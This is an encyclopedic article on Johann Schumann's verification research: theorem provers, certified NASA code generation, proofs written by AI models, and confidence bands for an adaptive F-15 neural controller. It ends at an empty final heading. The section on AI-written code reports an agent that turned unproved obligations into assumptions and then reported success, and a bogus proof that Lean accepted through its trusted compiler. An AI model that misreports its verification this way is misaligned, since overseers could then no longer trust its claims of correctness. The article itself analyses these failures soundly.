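# Johann Schumann on verifying adaptive systems and high-assurance software

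## Schumann's career and the 2014 interview

Johann Schumann is a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center in California who studies how to show that software is safe. Schumann has worked on programs that search for mathematical proofs, tools that write flight software together with evidence of its safety, neural networks that help to fly damaged aircraft, and monitors that watch a system while it runs. In May 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published the interview *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems*. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked how much mathematical methods can really improve safety. Schumann's answers are short, and more guarded than one might expect from someone who began in automated proof.

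### Career

Schumann studied computer science at the Technische Universität München and joined its AI research group in 1986. Schumann's *Curriculum vitae* dates the doctorate to 28 October 1991 and gives the thesis title as "Efficient Theorem Provers based on an Abstract Machine". A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a conjecture from given axioms. The search branches so fast that the program's speed determines what it can prove. The biography above the MIRI interview describes the thesis as work on parallel provers, which split the search among many processors. The title does not mention parallelism, but the two descriptions probably fit the same work, because *Johann Schumann*, a page in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists a 1991 technical report on parallelizing inference systems "by using an abstract machine".

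During the 1990s Schumann shifted from making provers faster to applying them to software, including the checking of cryptographic protocols. Schumann wrote a habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, on this subject and completed it in Munich on 9 February 2000. By then Schumann had already left Munich for NASA Ames, starting there in May 1999, according to the curriculum vitae, through Caelum Research and RIACS, a research institute at the center. In 2014 Schumann was chief scientist for computational sciences at the contractor SGT, and by May 2024 worked for the contractor KBR.

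Schumann has worked on neural networks throughout his career. In 1989 he and two colleagues published a paper on using back-propagation, the standard method for training such networks, to learn search heuristics for a theorem prover. In 2010 he and Yan Liu edited a book on neural networks in high-assurance systems. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) examines a network that uses a camera to steer an unmanned aircraft down a runway.

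The May 2026 version of rankdblp's *Johann Schumann*, another publication index, listed three items from 2025 and none from 2026. One of the three appeared in a neuroscience journal. *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Kulkarni and Schumann, 2025) is the closest in topic to the interview. It combines a monitor that checks timing rules with a probabilistic model that works out which fault is likely, using the electric powertrain of a drone as its example. Kulkarni and Schumann presented the paper at a conference in Nashville in September 2025, and Quinones-Grueiro, Biswas and Pill (2025) published it that November in *36th International Conference on Principles of Diagnosis and Resilient Systems*.

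### The terms, on a small example

A high-assurance system is one whose failure would do so much harm that people want strong evidence of its safety before they use it. Flight control is the usual example. A small, hypothetical routine in a flight computer that smooths the altitude reading can illustrate what such evidence consists of. A sensor delivers a number once a second. The routine keeps the last ten numbers in memory slots numbered 0 to 9, ignores any that the sensor has flagged as bad, averages the rest and passes the result to a low-altitude warning.

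The specification is the precise statement of what the routine must and must not do. Here it might require that the output equal the average of the good readings among the last ten, and that the routine never write outside its ten slots.

Verification checks whether the code meets that specification. Validation checks whether the routine does what its users need, and code can pass verification but fail validation. In a steady descent, an average over the last ten seconds lags about four and a half seconds behind the true altitude. An aircraft losing 100 feet a second would therefore be some 450 feet lower than the routine reports, and the warning would come late even though the code met its specification.

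Engineers usually treat the two checks together as "V&V". *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, a 2005 paper by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, described the US aviation regulator's requirements for these checks under DO-178B, its software standard at the time. Developers had to document the checks carefully, and the software had to behave in flight as it did during them.

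Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. If each altitude reading is a 16-bit number, ten readings have 2<sup>160</sup> possible combinations, or about 10<sup>48</sup>, which is too many to test. So engineers measure coverage, such as whether the tests have made every decision in the code go each possible way. Tests with good coverage find many faults, but as Jacklin and colleagues put it, testing "can never reveal the absence of errors".

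Formal methods are mathematical techniques for writing specifications and proving that software meets them. Take the rule about the ten slots. A write outside them is a buffer overflow, a common source of crashes and security holes. Suppose the routine starts at slot *i* = 0 and after each reading moves to

*i* ← (*i* + 1) mod 10.

Dividing a whole number by 10 leaves a remainder between 0 and 9. So if *i* was a legal slot before the step, it is still legal after it. Since the first slot is legal, all the later ones are too. This induction covers every combination of readings and a flight of any length.

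A proof that fails can be just as useful. The routine computes an average by dividing by the number of good readings, *n*. Proving that it never divides by zero requires showing that *n* > 0, which the prover cannot do because nothing prevents the sensor from flagging ten readings in a row. Tests with a healthy sensor would never have revealed this. Fixing the routine also requires a decision missing from the specification about what the warning system should receive when there are no good readings.

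Finally, a runtime monitor checks the system's behavior against stated rules while the system runs. It might raise an alarm when the smoothed altitude and the satellite-navigation altitude differ by more than 500 feet for five seconds. Such a rule can catch a sensor that has frozen and keeps sending the same plausible number, flagged as good. The routine's code has no bug in that case, so neither proving nor testing the code would have found the problem.

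### What Muehlhauser asked

MIRI posted its interview with Schumann on 24 May 2014 (MIRI 2014). Around the same time, it interviewed several other people about software verification, including Gerwin Klein, known for verification work on an operating-system kernel. Klein told MIRI that code that wasn't designed for verification is very difficult and costly to verify.

Muehlhauser asked Schumann three questions. He first asked why some parts of a system that Schumann and colleagues had described in 2006 need no trust. The system generates aerospace code along with independently checkable proofs that the code is safe. He then asked how much safer formal methods make software than normal engineering with extensive testing does, and whether anyone had measured the difference. Finally, he asked whether formal methods would eventually cope with harder properties, from collision avoidance up to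 "Asimovian" ones, meaning rules against harming people in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

Neural networks do not come up in the interview, although Schumann had co-edited a book on them four years earlier. Advanced AI comes up only through the Asimov question. Schumann replied that a number of issues need work before "we even come close" to properties like the laws of robotics, and spent most of the answer on trains, aircraft and cars with human operators. The interview also includes a joke about machine intelligence, prompted by a jet engine that would not shut down. Applying the interview to present-day AI therefore requires inferences that Schumann did not make.

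### Proof, testing and monitoring together

Schumann's general position, given in answer to the second question, is that formal methods can "substantially increase safety". Schumann is most confident about a narrow class of properties: no buffer overflow, no division by zero, and no use of a variable before it has a value. These are easy to state and mean the same thing in every program, so nobody has to write a new specification for each project. The tools are also fast. Jacklin and colleagues mention a static analyzer, a program that inspects code without executing it, which checked hundreds of thousands of lines of spacecraft code in under half an hour. The weakness of such analyzers is that they produce false alarms, which engineers must sort through by hand.

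Beyond that class, Schumann is much less confident, because someone has to specify what the software should do. For any software of reasonable complexity, Schumann would expect at least as many bugs in the specification as in the code. They told Muehlhauser that proving the absence of buffer overflows should therefore reduce testing but not eliminate it. Since testing is always finite, monitoring in operation should handle the remaining problems, such as dormant bugs or an environment the designers did not foresee.

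The altitude routine shows why this is sensible. The proof covers every input, but only for the properties that someone thought to state. A test runs the actual program on the actual computer and can reveal faults outside those properties, but it covers only a tiny share of the inputs. The monitor checks only the inputs that occur in use, as they occur, when it may be too late to do much about them.

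Other tools have similar gaps. A model checker explores every possible path through a model of a program, and Jacklin and colleagues credit such tools with finding rare clashes between parallel tasks that ordinary tests may never trigger. But quantities like speed and position vary continuously, so the engineer has to round them coarsely to keep the number of cases finite. If the rounding is too coarse, the search can miss important states and still look exhaustive.

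### How much safer?

Schumann knew of no empirical tests of how much safer formal methods make software, and thought such tests "would be very hard to carry out in an unbiased way". They suggested that work on cost and reliability modeling, such as Barry Boehm's, might give some insight, but said they would need to look. This was one expert's knowledge in 2014, and other people may have measured the effect by then or since.

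Schumann did not explain the difficulty, but the reasons are easy to infer. A fair trial would need two comparable teams to build the same system, one with formal methods and one without. In practice, projects that choose formal methods tend to have unusual budgets and unusually careful engineers, either of which could explain a good result. The number of bugs found later also depends on how hard people looked for them.

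Counting accidents is worse, because they are so rare. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. To say with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million hours, we need that chance to be at most 5% when λ is one in a million, so the program must run for about three million hours without a failure. A comparison would require this for at least two programs.

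Schumann did cite some successes. Engineers used the B method, a formal development technique, for the automatic train control on Line 14 of the Paris Metro, and Airbus uses a form of static analysis on safety-critical aircraft software. These cases are good evidence that formal methods can work on large systems in daily use, but they provide little evidence of how much the methods help, since nobody built a conventional version of the Line 14 software for comparison.

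### Heimdahl's caution

Without such measurements, the case for combining methods rests on the argument that each covers gaps in the others. Schumann had co-written a paper that raised a doubt about this in 2005, nine years before the interview. In it, Jacklin and colleagues conclude that certifying flight software that learns will probably take a combination of analysis, tools and simulation. They also cite a warning from the software engineer Mats Heimdahl that a combination does not guarantee success, because nobody knows how much confidence several tools deserve compared with one.

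Heimdahl had aimed the warning at N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system compares their outputs. The method relies on different teams making different mistakes. If they make the same ones, the extra versions add little.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that proof, testing and monitoring each miss one dangerous bug in ten. If their misses are independent, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But suppose one dangerous bug in twenty comes from an error in the specification, and all three methods check the software against that specification. All three miss those bugs, so at least one dangerous bug in twenty gets through. That is at least fifty times the rate for independent misses, even though each method alone still misses only one in ten.

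Schumann's three methods differ more from one another than three versions of one program would, which is a good reason to combine them. A monitor that consults a second instrument will detect a frozen sensor, however the code was produced. But all three methods rely on the specification, where Schumann expects as many bugs as in the code. If the specification of the altitude routine omits lag, the proof will succeed, tests that compare the output with the specified average will pass, and a monitor that checks for the same average will raise no alarm. A pilot in a simulator might well notice that the warning comes late. So the most valuable addition to a proof may be a check by someone who has not read the specification, rather than another tool that relies on it.

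The caution also applies to Schumann's claim that proofs can reduce testing. If a proof soundly rules out buffer overflows, a team can safely drop tests that check only for them. But most tests check more than one thing. A simulated flight added to find overflows may also reveal a late warning, and a team that cancels it loses both checks. To judge whether the trade is worthwhile, the team would need to know the relative value of proofs and tests, which Heimdahl thought nobody knew.

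The question was still open in Schumann's own work ten years after the interview. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat et al., 2024), a NASA report that Schumann co-authored, defines assurance as "justified confidence" that people can rely on a product. It lists many kinds of evidence that would help justify such confidence in aircraft components that use machine learning, but leaves it to a future revision to specify how much evidence would be enough.

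## Proofs that a small program can check

Tools that check software are usually large programs themselves. A theorem prover or code generator can run to tens of thousands of lines, which Schumann told Muehlhauser was more than anyone could formally verify with the technology of 2014. Schumann instead leaves the large program unverified and uses a small program to check each of its results.

### Finding and checking

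Schumann's example is a program that finds prime factors. To factor 8051 by trying primes in order, a program fails with 22 of them before it finds that 83 divides the number exactly, giving 97. Numbers with hundreds of digits require far more elaborate methods, with plenty of room for bugs. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051. A multiplication routine is easy to verify, and once it has confirmed the product, it no longer matters how the large program found the factors. The check has to run on every result, because one correct answer doesn't guarantee the next, but it takes very little time.

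Multiplying the factors confirms only their product. A faulty program might return 3 and 8,051 as the prime factors of 24,153, and the checker would accept them because the product is right, although 8,051 is not prime. To catch this error, the checker would also have to test whether each factor is prime. Any checker can only reject wrong answers, so the large program may still fail to find a correct one.

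### From a generated program to a certificate

Denney, Fischer and Schumann (2006), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Automated Theorem Provers in Software Certification*, applied this idea to two NASA code generators. AutoBayes turns a statistical model into a data-analysis program that estimates the model's parameters. AutoFilter writes Kalman filters, which estimate something like a spacecraft's orientation by combining a prediction with noisy sensor readings. Both generators start from generic algorithms and fill in the details for the problem at hand. Certifying the result takes five steps:

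1. The generator writes the program together with annotations, which are logical statements about what holds at particular points in the code. The most important are loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop.
2. A verification condition generator works backwards through the annotated code. At each statement it applies the safety policy, the rules that define safe operations, and produces proof obligations, the formulas that must be true if the code is safe.
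3. A simplifier rewrites the obligations into easier ones.
4. A theorem prover searches for a proof of each obligation. It uses a domain theory, a set of axioms about things like arithmetic, arrays and matrices.
5. A proof checker goes through each proof. The proofs that pass are the certificate, which someone else can check again.

The generator and the prover are the largest parts, and neither needs to be trusted. If the generator writes unsafe code or a false annotation, at least one obligation will be false and have no valid proof. If a bug in the prover produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it.

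Errors elsewhere are more dangerous. If the verification condition generator overlooked an array access, no obligation would cover that access and the certificate would still look complete. Denney and colleagues therefore kept the generator simple enough that a person can confirm it follows the rules by reading it, although this makes its formulas longer. The proof checker has to be right for the same reason. The simplifier is easier to deal with because a prover can check each of its steps. When the simplifier replaces a formula *T* with a simpler formula *S*, the prover checks that *S* implies *T*.

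The safety policy and the domain theory remain unchecked, because there is nothing more basic to check them against. If two axioms contradict each other, every formula follows from them, including the false proof obligations, and all the proofs will pass the checker.

Muehlhauser asked why the user's description of the problem doesn't need to be trusted either. Schumann's answer dealt mainly with the size of the tools, but a simpler reason is that the certificate covers only the safety policy. If a user describes the wrong statistical model, the system can still correctly certify that the program meets that policy, even though it computes the wrong thing.

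### A loop that sums an array

Suppose an array *a* has *n* elements, numbered 0 to *n* − 1, and a program adds them up. It starts with *i* = 0 and, as long as *i* < *n*, adds *a*[*i*] to the total and increases *i* by one. The array-bounds policy requires 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* − 1 at every access. The generator supplies the invariant 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*, which is true at the start because *i* is 0. The obligation for the access is then

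(0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* and *i* < *n*) ⇒ 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* − 1.

This holds, since a whole number below *n* is at most *n* − 1. Another obligation requires each pass to preserve the invariant. It holds too, because if *i* < *n* then *i* + 1 ≤ *n*.

Now suppose the loop runs as long as *i* ≤ *n*, which is a common slip. The obligation becomes

(0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* and *i* ≤ *n*) ⇒ 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* − 1,

which is false when *i* = *n*. With five elements, the program would read *a*[5] when the last element is *a*[4]. No correct prover can prove this obligation, so the program gets no certificate.

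A false annotation would not make the program verifiable. The invariant 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* − 1 would allow the access to be proved safe, but the loop iteration with *i* = *n* − 1 raises *i* to *n* and breaks the invariant, so a different proof obligation fails.

A loop that stops one element too early satisfies all the obligations but returns the wrong sum. Catching this error requires a specification of what the sum should be.

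### How well the provers did

Denney and colleagues tried the system on four generated programs of 431 to 1,157 lines, including annotations. One came from the attitude control of the Deep Space One probe and one from a simulation of the Space Shuttle docking with the International Space Station. The other two analyzed Hubble images of planetary nebulae. Checking each program against the policies that applied to it produced 366 obligations. The team prepared these in seven versions, with different amounts of simplification, which gave each prover more than 25,000 tasks. Each prover had 60 seconds per task.

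The table gives the share of tasks proved, from the weakest to the strongest of the seven provers in the main comparison (DCTP, E-Setheo, E, Gandalf, Otter, Spass and Vampire).

| Safety policy | What the program must do | Before simplification | After full simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array bounds | Access only elements that exist | 85.5–99.1% | 100% |
| Initialization | Set every variable before reading it | 6.7–72.6% | 95.7–100% |
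| Sensor input | Use every sensor reading | 26.3–68.4% | 60.0–100% |
| Matrix symmetry | Keep certain matrices symmetric | 16.7–50.0% | 99.0–100% |
| Vector norm | Keep certain lists of numbers adding up to one | 31.5–72.2% | 92.8–100% |

With full simplification, one version of E-Setheo proved every valid obligation. Two obligations were invalid because the original specifications of both Kalman filters left part of the initial state unused.

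Most failures had little to do with deep mathematics. The raw obligations joined many claims into one formula and included facts irrelevant to the line of code in question. Splitting them up helped a great deal. The provers also failed at some tasks that look trivial to a person. Changing the diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix leaves it symmetric, but E-Setheo could not prove this for a 2×2 matrix with two changes. Spass could, but it failed at 3×3, and the NASA programs had matrices up to 6×6 with 36 changes. The team handled such cases with special rewrite rules. One rule for the symmetry policy uses the fact that *A* + *BCB*<sup>T</sup> is symmetric whenever *A* and *C* are. Such rules make the proofs easier, but someone has to check that the rules are correct.

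The percentages also make the results look better than they are. Splitting an obligation into many easy pieces raises the success rate, but a single failure still prevents certification. Vampire proved 99.8% of the 582 simplified initialization tasks, and the one it missed left a program uncertified.

Proof checking lagged behind proof finding, although it should be easier. Few provers produced proofs with enough detail to check, and almost no dedicated checkers existed for the fast provers. The team used Ivy, which combines the older prover Otter with a formally verified checker. Ivy handled all the simplified array-bounds tasks, but only 89.2% of those for initialization and 65.0% of those for sensor input. Denney and colleagues called the provers "the weakest link in the certification chain". *Practical Proof Checking*, a separate study of the same kind of NASA code, used another prover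 to confirm each step and verified 129 of 131 proofs from two faster provers, most in under 30 seconds. Denney and colleagues note that checking one prover with another gives only limited assurance, because the second prover is also unverified.

### Provers for engineers

Schumann had foreseen these difficulties in *Automated Theorem Proving in High-Quality Software Design*, where he compared provers to racing cars, which are fast but lack the headlights needed in everyday traffic. Researchers had tuned the provers on small, hard problems from mathematics, but software produces long, mostly easy formulas with many axioms that the proof does not need.

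Schumann's book *Automated Theorem Proving in Software Engineering* (2001) characterizes the proof tasks that arise in software development, so that an engineer can judge whether a prover is likely to handle them. It also covers techniques for controlling provers and for handling tasks they cannot do directly, such as proofs by induction. Its case studies are on verifying communication and security protocols and searching for reusable software components.

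The shorter paper reports results for the component search, in which a prover decides whether a library function meets an engineer's specification. With 60 seconds per task, Spass found just over 71% of the suitable components, and several provers running in parallel found 80%. In another experiment that Schumann cites, cutting the axioms from over 500 to a well-chosen set of under 100 raised the number of theorems that the prover Setheo could prove from 18 to 29.

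Schumann's main advice is to hide the prover. One tool for checking security protocols took its input in the language of protocols and returned a readable proof in the same terms. When a conjecture is false, the tool should give the engineer something useful, such as a counterexample. The 2006 system partly did this, with a browser that linked each obligation to the lines of code behind it. Engineers needed such help because a failed proof can mean a bug in the program, a bad annotation, a gap in the axioms or a prover that ran out of time. Denney and Fischer later described AutoCert, a tool that supports certification independently of any particular code generator, in *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software*.

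### Errors in the rules

Schumann called having to trust the safety policy and the domain theory the practical bottleneck, and better tools do not help with it. In Schumann's experience, a formula longer than five lines very likely contains a bug, and "there is no easy way around that". Schumann offered no data for this rule of thumb, but the domain theory in the 2006 evaluation had 44 fixed axioms, plus others the system generated for each task, so there were many opportunities for error. The factoring trick does not help here, because no small program can check whether a formula expresses what its author meant. Specifications in general have the same problem, and Schumann expects them to contain at least as many bugs as the code.

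The best reply is that people can reuse rules and test them. The array-bounds policy is short and applies to every program in a language, so a team can review it thoroughly once, and each use is another chance to find a mistake. Amazon benefits from this kind of reuse. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning*, Cook, a vice president at Amazon, explains that the company spent ten years building proofs for its critical security components and can now apply the same tools to changes made by AI agents.

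Testing a specification means trying it on right answers, which it should accept, and wrong ones, which it should reject. Suppose a specification requires only that the sum of a list of positive numbers be at least as large as each number in the list. For the list 5, 3, 7, it accepts the correct answer, 15, but it also accepts 100, so testing it with 100 shows that the specification is too weak.

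Both remedies have limits. Rules about array bounds can be reused because they don't depend on a program's purpose. But the symmetry and norm policies each suited only one kind of program, and a new system needs a new specification of what it should do. An error in a reused rule also affects every program that relies on it. Tests of a specification cover only the cases that someone thought of, and they require someone to know the right answer. People may not agree on that answer. Cook counts getting groups to agree on rules among the biggest challenges in the field.

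### AI-written code and proofs

Schumann's argument does not depend on what the untrusted component is. It should therefore apply to a language model that writes code and proofs, although Schumann was not discussing one.

Models have greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the engineers who verified the seL4 operating-system kernel spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. The blog's author wrote a decompression program in Lean, a language that can express both programs and proofs about them. Several models could prove strong properties of the program's decoding table in about 20 minutes. Lean checks the proof, so its contents hardly matter as long as the statement being proved is correct.

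Success still varied with the language and the task. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for verified code. The models succeeded on 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but on only 26.8% in Lean. On the 77 classical algorithms of *AlgoVeri* (2026), the success rates were 40.3% in Dafny and 7.8% in Lean. By June 2026, *AxDafny* (2026) had reported 92.7% on a different set of 782 Dafny tasks.

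Software proved correct this way holds up well in testing. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct. More than 105 million runs on automatically varied inputs found no memory errors in the library's own code. They found a crash in a file parser that nobody had verified and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program depends on.

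Proofs in mathematics depend on trusted components too. After Anthropic completed a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a bogus proof that Lean also accepted. The flaw was outside the kernel, the small core that checks Lean proofs. The bogus proof used an option that adds the compiler to the trusted components, and the compiled code disagreed with Lean's logic about one operation. This disagreement produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers fixed the flaw within days, and listing the proof's assumptions in Lean would have revealed the extra one.

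Wrong specifications are harder to spot. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify a large collection of security software with 49,280 proof obligations. The prover proved every one, but the software still had serious bugs. In a program for secure remote login, an agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. No obligation covered their order, so the error was found only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with an independent implementation. An encryption routine passed its proofs and its tests at the smallest setting, but was wrong at the larger ones.

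A human reviewer noticed that one agent had also failed to prove some obligations, marked them as assumptions, and then reported success. In the NASA design, the untrusted generator wrote the annotations, but people wrote the safety policy. An agent that can add assumptions or write its own specification is changing the part that has to be trusted, so Schumann's argument no longer applies.

High verification rates can therefore be weak evidence that programs are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system for generating Dafny code, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs on one benchmark. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the clause that states what the result must be, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification. The verifier had checked little more than that the programs were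 well formed and would terminate. The model was probably copying the example in its prompt, which also had no postcondition.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires such a reference. On two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from translating the code into another language or from faulty tests. But weak specifications were common even among programs that worked. Of the 1,316 programs that passed both the verifier and the tests, only 535 passed further checks, which included testing the specification on right and wrong outputs.

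Some specifications are too weak. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a routine that should switch a letter between lower and upper case. The model's specification covered only lower-case input and required only that the result be some capital letter, so turning "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. Other specifications omit a requirement, such as a limit on running time or memory. *AxDafny* verified programs for 52 of 100 harder programming tasks, but only six of those programs passed the original tests. Forty-four were too slow, and two used too much memory.

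The most worrying specifications copy a bug from the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) asked models to write specifications for programs, some of which were faulty. When a specification accepted a faulty program, the model had more often copied the program's mistake than written something too weak. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts in two groups of simple programs were 38 and 25. A proof against a specification that copies a bug certifies the bug as intended behavior. It would be safer to write the specification from the requirements before any person or model has seen the code.

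## Measuring confidence in a neural network that learns in flight

A proof about a program produced by NASA's code generators holds until someone changes the code. An adaptive controller, however, changes its own parameters during operation, so the controller that lands an aircraft may differ from the one engineers checked on the ground. Schumann worked on this problem in NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project, which added a neural network to the flight controls of a modified F-15 fighter to help a pilot keep flying it after damage.

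### The F-15 controller

Gupta and Schumann describe the controller in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* (2004). It combines the pilot's stick movements with the airspeed, altitude and angle of attack to work out how the aircraft should move. An inverse model then uses the equations of flight to calculate the control-surface movements that should produce that motion. On an undamaged aircraft, these calculated movements need little correction. If a surface jams or breaks, the equations no longer fit the aircraft, and it deviates from the motion the pilot asked for. The neural network uses that deviation to learn a correction.

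If damage halves the effect of the controls, a pilot who asks for a pitch rate of 10 degrees per second gets 5. The network has to learn to raise the command sent to the inverse model to 20 so that the aircraft pitches at 10.

Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the equations for the version that flew. The network's correction is a weighted sum of terms *B*, each of which combines sensor readings and commands in a fixed way. Only the weights change. Each weight *w* follows a rule of the form

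d*w*/d*t* = −*G*(*ZB* + *L*|*Z*|*w*).

Here *Z* is a learning signal computed from the difference between the desired and actual motion, and *G* sets the speed of learning. The term with *L* pulls the weight back toward zero, which helps keep it from growing without limit.

Early versions of the system used two networks, one trained in advance with fixed weights and one that learned in flight. In *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, Mackall, Nelson and Schumann (2002) gave a detailed checklist for the fixed network. It includes confirming that the weights do not change when loaded into the flight system, and comparing the network's outputs with the desired values to find the smallest, largest and average errors. The report did not try to cover the learning network fully, because NASA was still researching how to verify one.

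### Why learning is hard to verify

Jacklin and colleagues point out that adaptive software is deterministic, meaning that it behaves the same way every time if it receives the same inputs and starts in the same state. It is hard to verify because engineers cannot reproduce every sequence of inputs in advance. They also cannot fix the starting state, because a pilot may switch the learning on, or a computer may restart, in the middle of a flight. Engineers therefore need to show that learning converges to a good solution from many starting points, does so quickly enough, and remains stable along the way.

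Convergence can fail because most learning algorithms make small changes that reduce the error and stop when no small change helps. They may stop at a local solution, which is better than its neighbors but worse than the global solution, the best one overall. The starting weights determine which solution the algorithm reaches. Networks for flight control often have more adjustable parameters than the aircraft has independent ways to move, which usually creates many local solutions.

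Good control can also interfere with learning. Once the aircraft flies well, the commands hardly change, and most of the variation in the sensor readings is noise, which the algorithm may then fit. Engineers can pause the learning or add small disturbances to the commands to keep the data informative, but Jacklin and colleagues warn that such fixes are very difficult to verify.

Speed matters because a damaged aircraft may need useful learning within a few seconds. Learning faster can make the system unstable, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a single weight has a correct value, and each step changes the error in the weight according to

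new error = (1 − *ks*) × old error,

where *k* is the learning gain and *s* is the strength of the aircraft's response. On a healthy aircraft with *s* = 1, a gain of 0.5 halves the error at each step. A gain of 1.2 looks better, since it overshoots slightly but leaves only a fifth of the error. Now suppose a failure doubles *s*. With the gain of 1.2, the multiplier becomes −1.4, so the error swings from side to side and grows by 40% each time. The setting that worked best on the healthy aircraft is unstable on the damaged one. Real algorithms have a similar problem, because their stability depends on statistics of the inputs that engineers generally do not know in advance.

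Lyapunov analysis can establish stability without solving the equations of motion. The engineer looks for a quantity that behaves like energy and shows that it falls whenever the error is large, which means the error eventually stays within some bound. Larson and colleagues report such a proof for the F-15 controller, covering both the tracking error and the network's weights.

However, Jacklin and colleagues note that the theory gives neither the size of the bound nor the time needed to reach it. An error that settles within 0.1 degrees per second after two seconds satisfies the theorem, but so does one that settles within 20 degrees per second after a minute, which could put the pilot in serious trouble.

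Weights can also stay bounded without settling. When a pilot tested the F-15 controller in a simulator with no failure, four of the weights for yaw kept growing throughout the test. They remained far below one and caused only a small disturbance when the network was switched off, so the engineers accepted the result, though a longer flight might have given a less reassuring one.

### How the Confidence Tool works

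Since proofs leave these gaps, Gupta and Schumann built the Confidence Tool to estimate how reliable the network's output is as it learns. Ordinary training gives each weight a single value, but the tool's Bayesian approach assigns probabilities to different values based on the data so far. If many different values fit the data well, the output is uncertain. The tool expresses this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a band around the output that should contain the true value with 95% probability.

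Gupta and Schumann's paper does not include the formula. A standard textbook approximation, for a network with one weight, is

variance = 1/*b* + *g*²/*a*.

The first term represents noise in the data, where *b* is the precision of the noise, or one divided by its variance. The second term represents uncertainty about the weight, where *a* is the precision of the weight and *g* is how much the output changes when the weight changes by one unit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the output.

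With *b* = 100, *g* = 2 and *a* = 50, the variance is 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3 and the band is about ±0.59. If further data raise *a* to 400, the variance falls to 0.02 and the band narrows to about ±0.28. Learning can never narrow it below about ±0.20 in this example, because the noise remains even when the weight is known exactly.

Engineers can use the tool before deployment or during a flight. Jacklin and colleagues suggest that its output could signal when to start and stop learning. They consider it an advantage that the tool has only two tuning parameters, which engineers can calculate from preliminary information about the noise.

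### What the simulations found

In 2004, Gupta and Schumann reported three simulated F-15 flights in which the pilot gave a command after 1.5 seconds. The healthy aircraft needed only a small correction, and the band widened while the network adapted and then narrowed again. In the other two flights, a control surface jammed at the moment of the command, at a different angle in each. The network had to produce much larger corrections, and the bands were much wider. With one of these failures, which was close to the limit of stability, the correction swung up and down in large waves and the band was very wide.

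Gupta, Guenther and colleagues later simulated a failure of the canards, the small movable surfaces in front of the F-15's wings, at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. The pilot repeatedly moved the stick one way and then the other. The band was narrow before the failure, widened sharply after it, and narrowed as further commands gave the network more to learn from.

These results show that the band responds sensibly to damage and learning, but not that it is accurate, because neither paper reports how often the true value fell inside it. A band that contained the true value only 70% of the time could widen and narrow in the same way. Testing the 95% figure would require many simulated failures in which the correct output was known.

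Gupta and colleagues also examined whether the network made the aircraft easier to fly. They varied the canard gain, which sets how strongly and in which direction the canards respond, from −0.5 to 2. For negative gains, the network noticeably reduced the sudden pitching caused by the failure. For positive gains, the pitching was smaller to begin with, and the network did not reduce it. After the initial disturbance, the network made no visible difference to how the aircraft responded to the pilot.

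Even a fully trained network did not restore the original handling. Gupta and colleagues fitted a simple model of pitch response to the healthy aircraft and to the damaged one with its trained network. The damping ratio, which measures how strongly oscillations die away, fell from 1.1 to 0.63, and the delay rose from 0.005 to 0.026 seconds. The model fitted the damaged aircraft less well, so the numbers for that aircraft are rough. A narrow band can therefore show that a network has settled on a correction even if the correction does little for the pilot.

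### Limits of the band

The calculation assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, but damage can produce errors that don't. Jacklin and colleagues give the example of a stuck rudder, which pushes the aircraft steadily to one side. If the tool treats a steady error as random noise around the right answer, it may put the band in the wrong place.

Jacklin and colleagues, who include Schumann and Gupta, also acknowledge that the tool cannot distinguish a local solution from a global one. The approximation above suggests why. The precision *a* depends on how quickly the fit gets worse as the weight moves away from its current value. A poor local solution can still be much better than its immediate neighbors, which gives a large *a* and a narrow band. The formula does not account for better solutions further away. This is the most serious weakness for safety, because a pilot or monitor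 would be most likely to rely on the network when the band is narrow.

The book that Schumann and Yan Liu edited in 2010 covers methods for other parts of the problem, including delay margins, which measure how much delay a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, and pruning, which removes unnecessary parts of a network. The book's applications include the F-15, submarines, car engines and crude oil blending. A delay margin would complement the Confidence Tool, since a network can estimate its correction precisely and still deliver it too late.

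### What happened in flight

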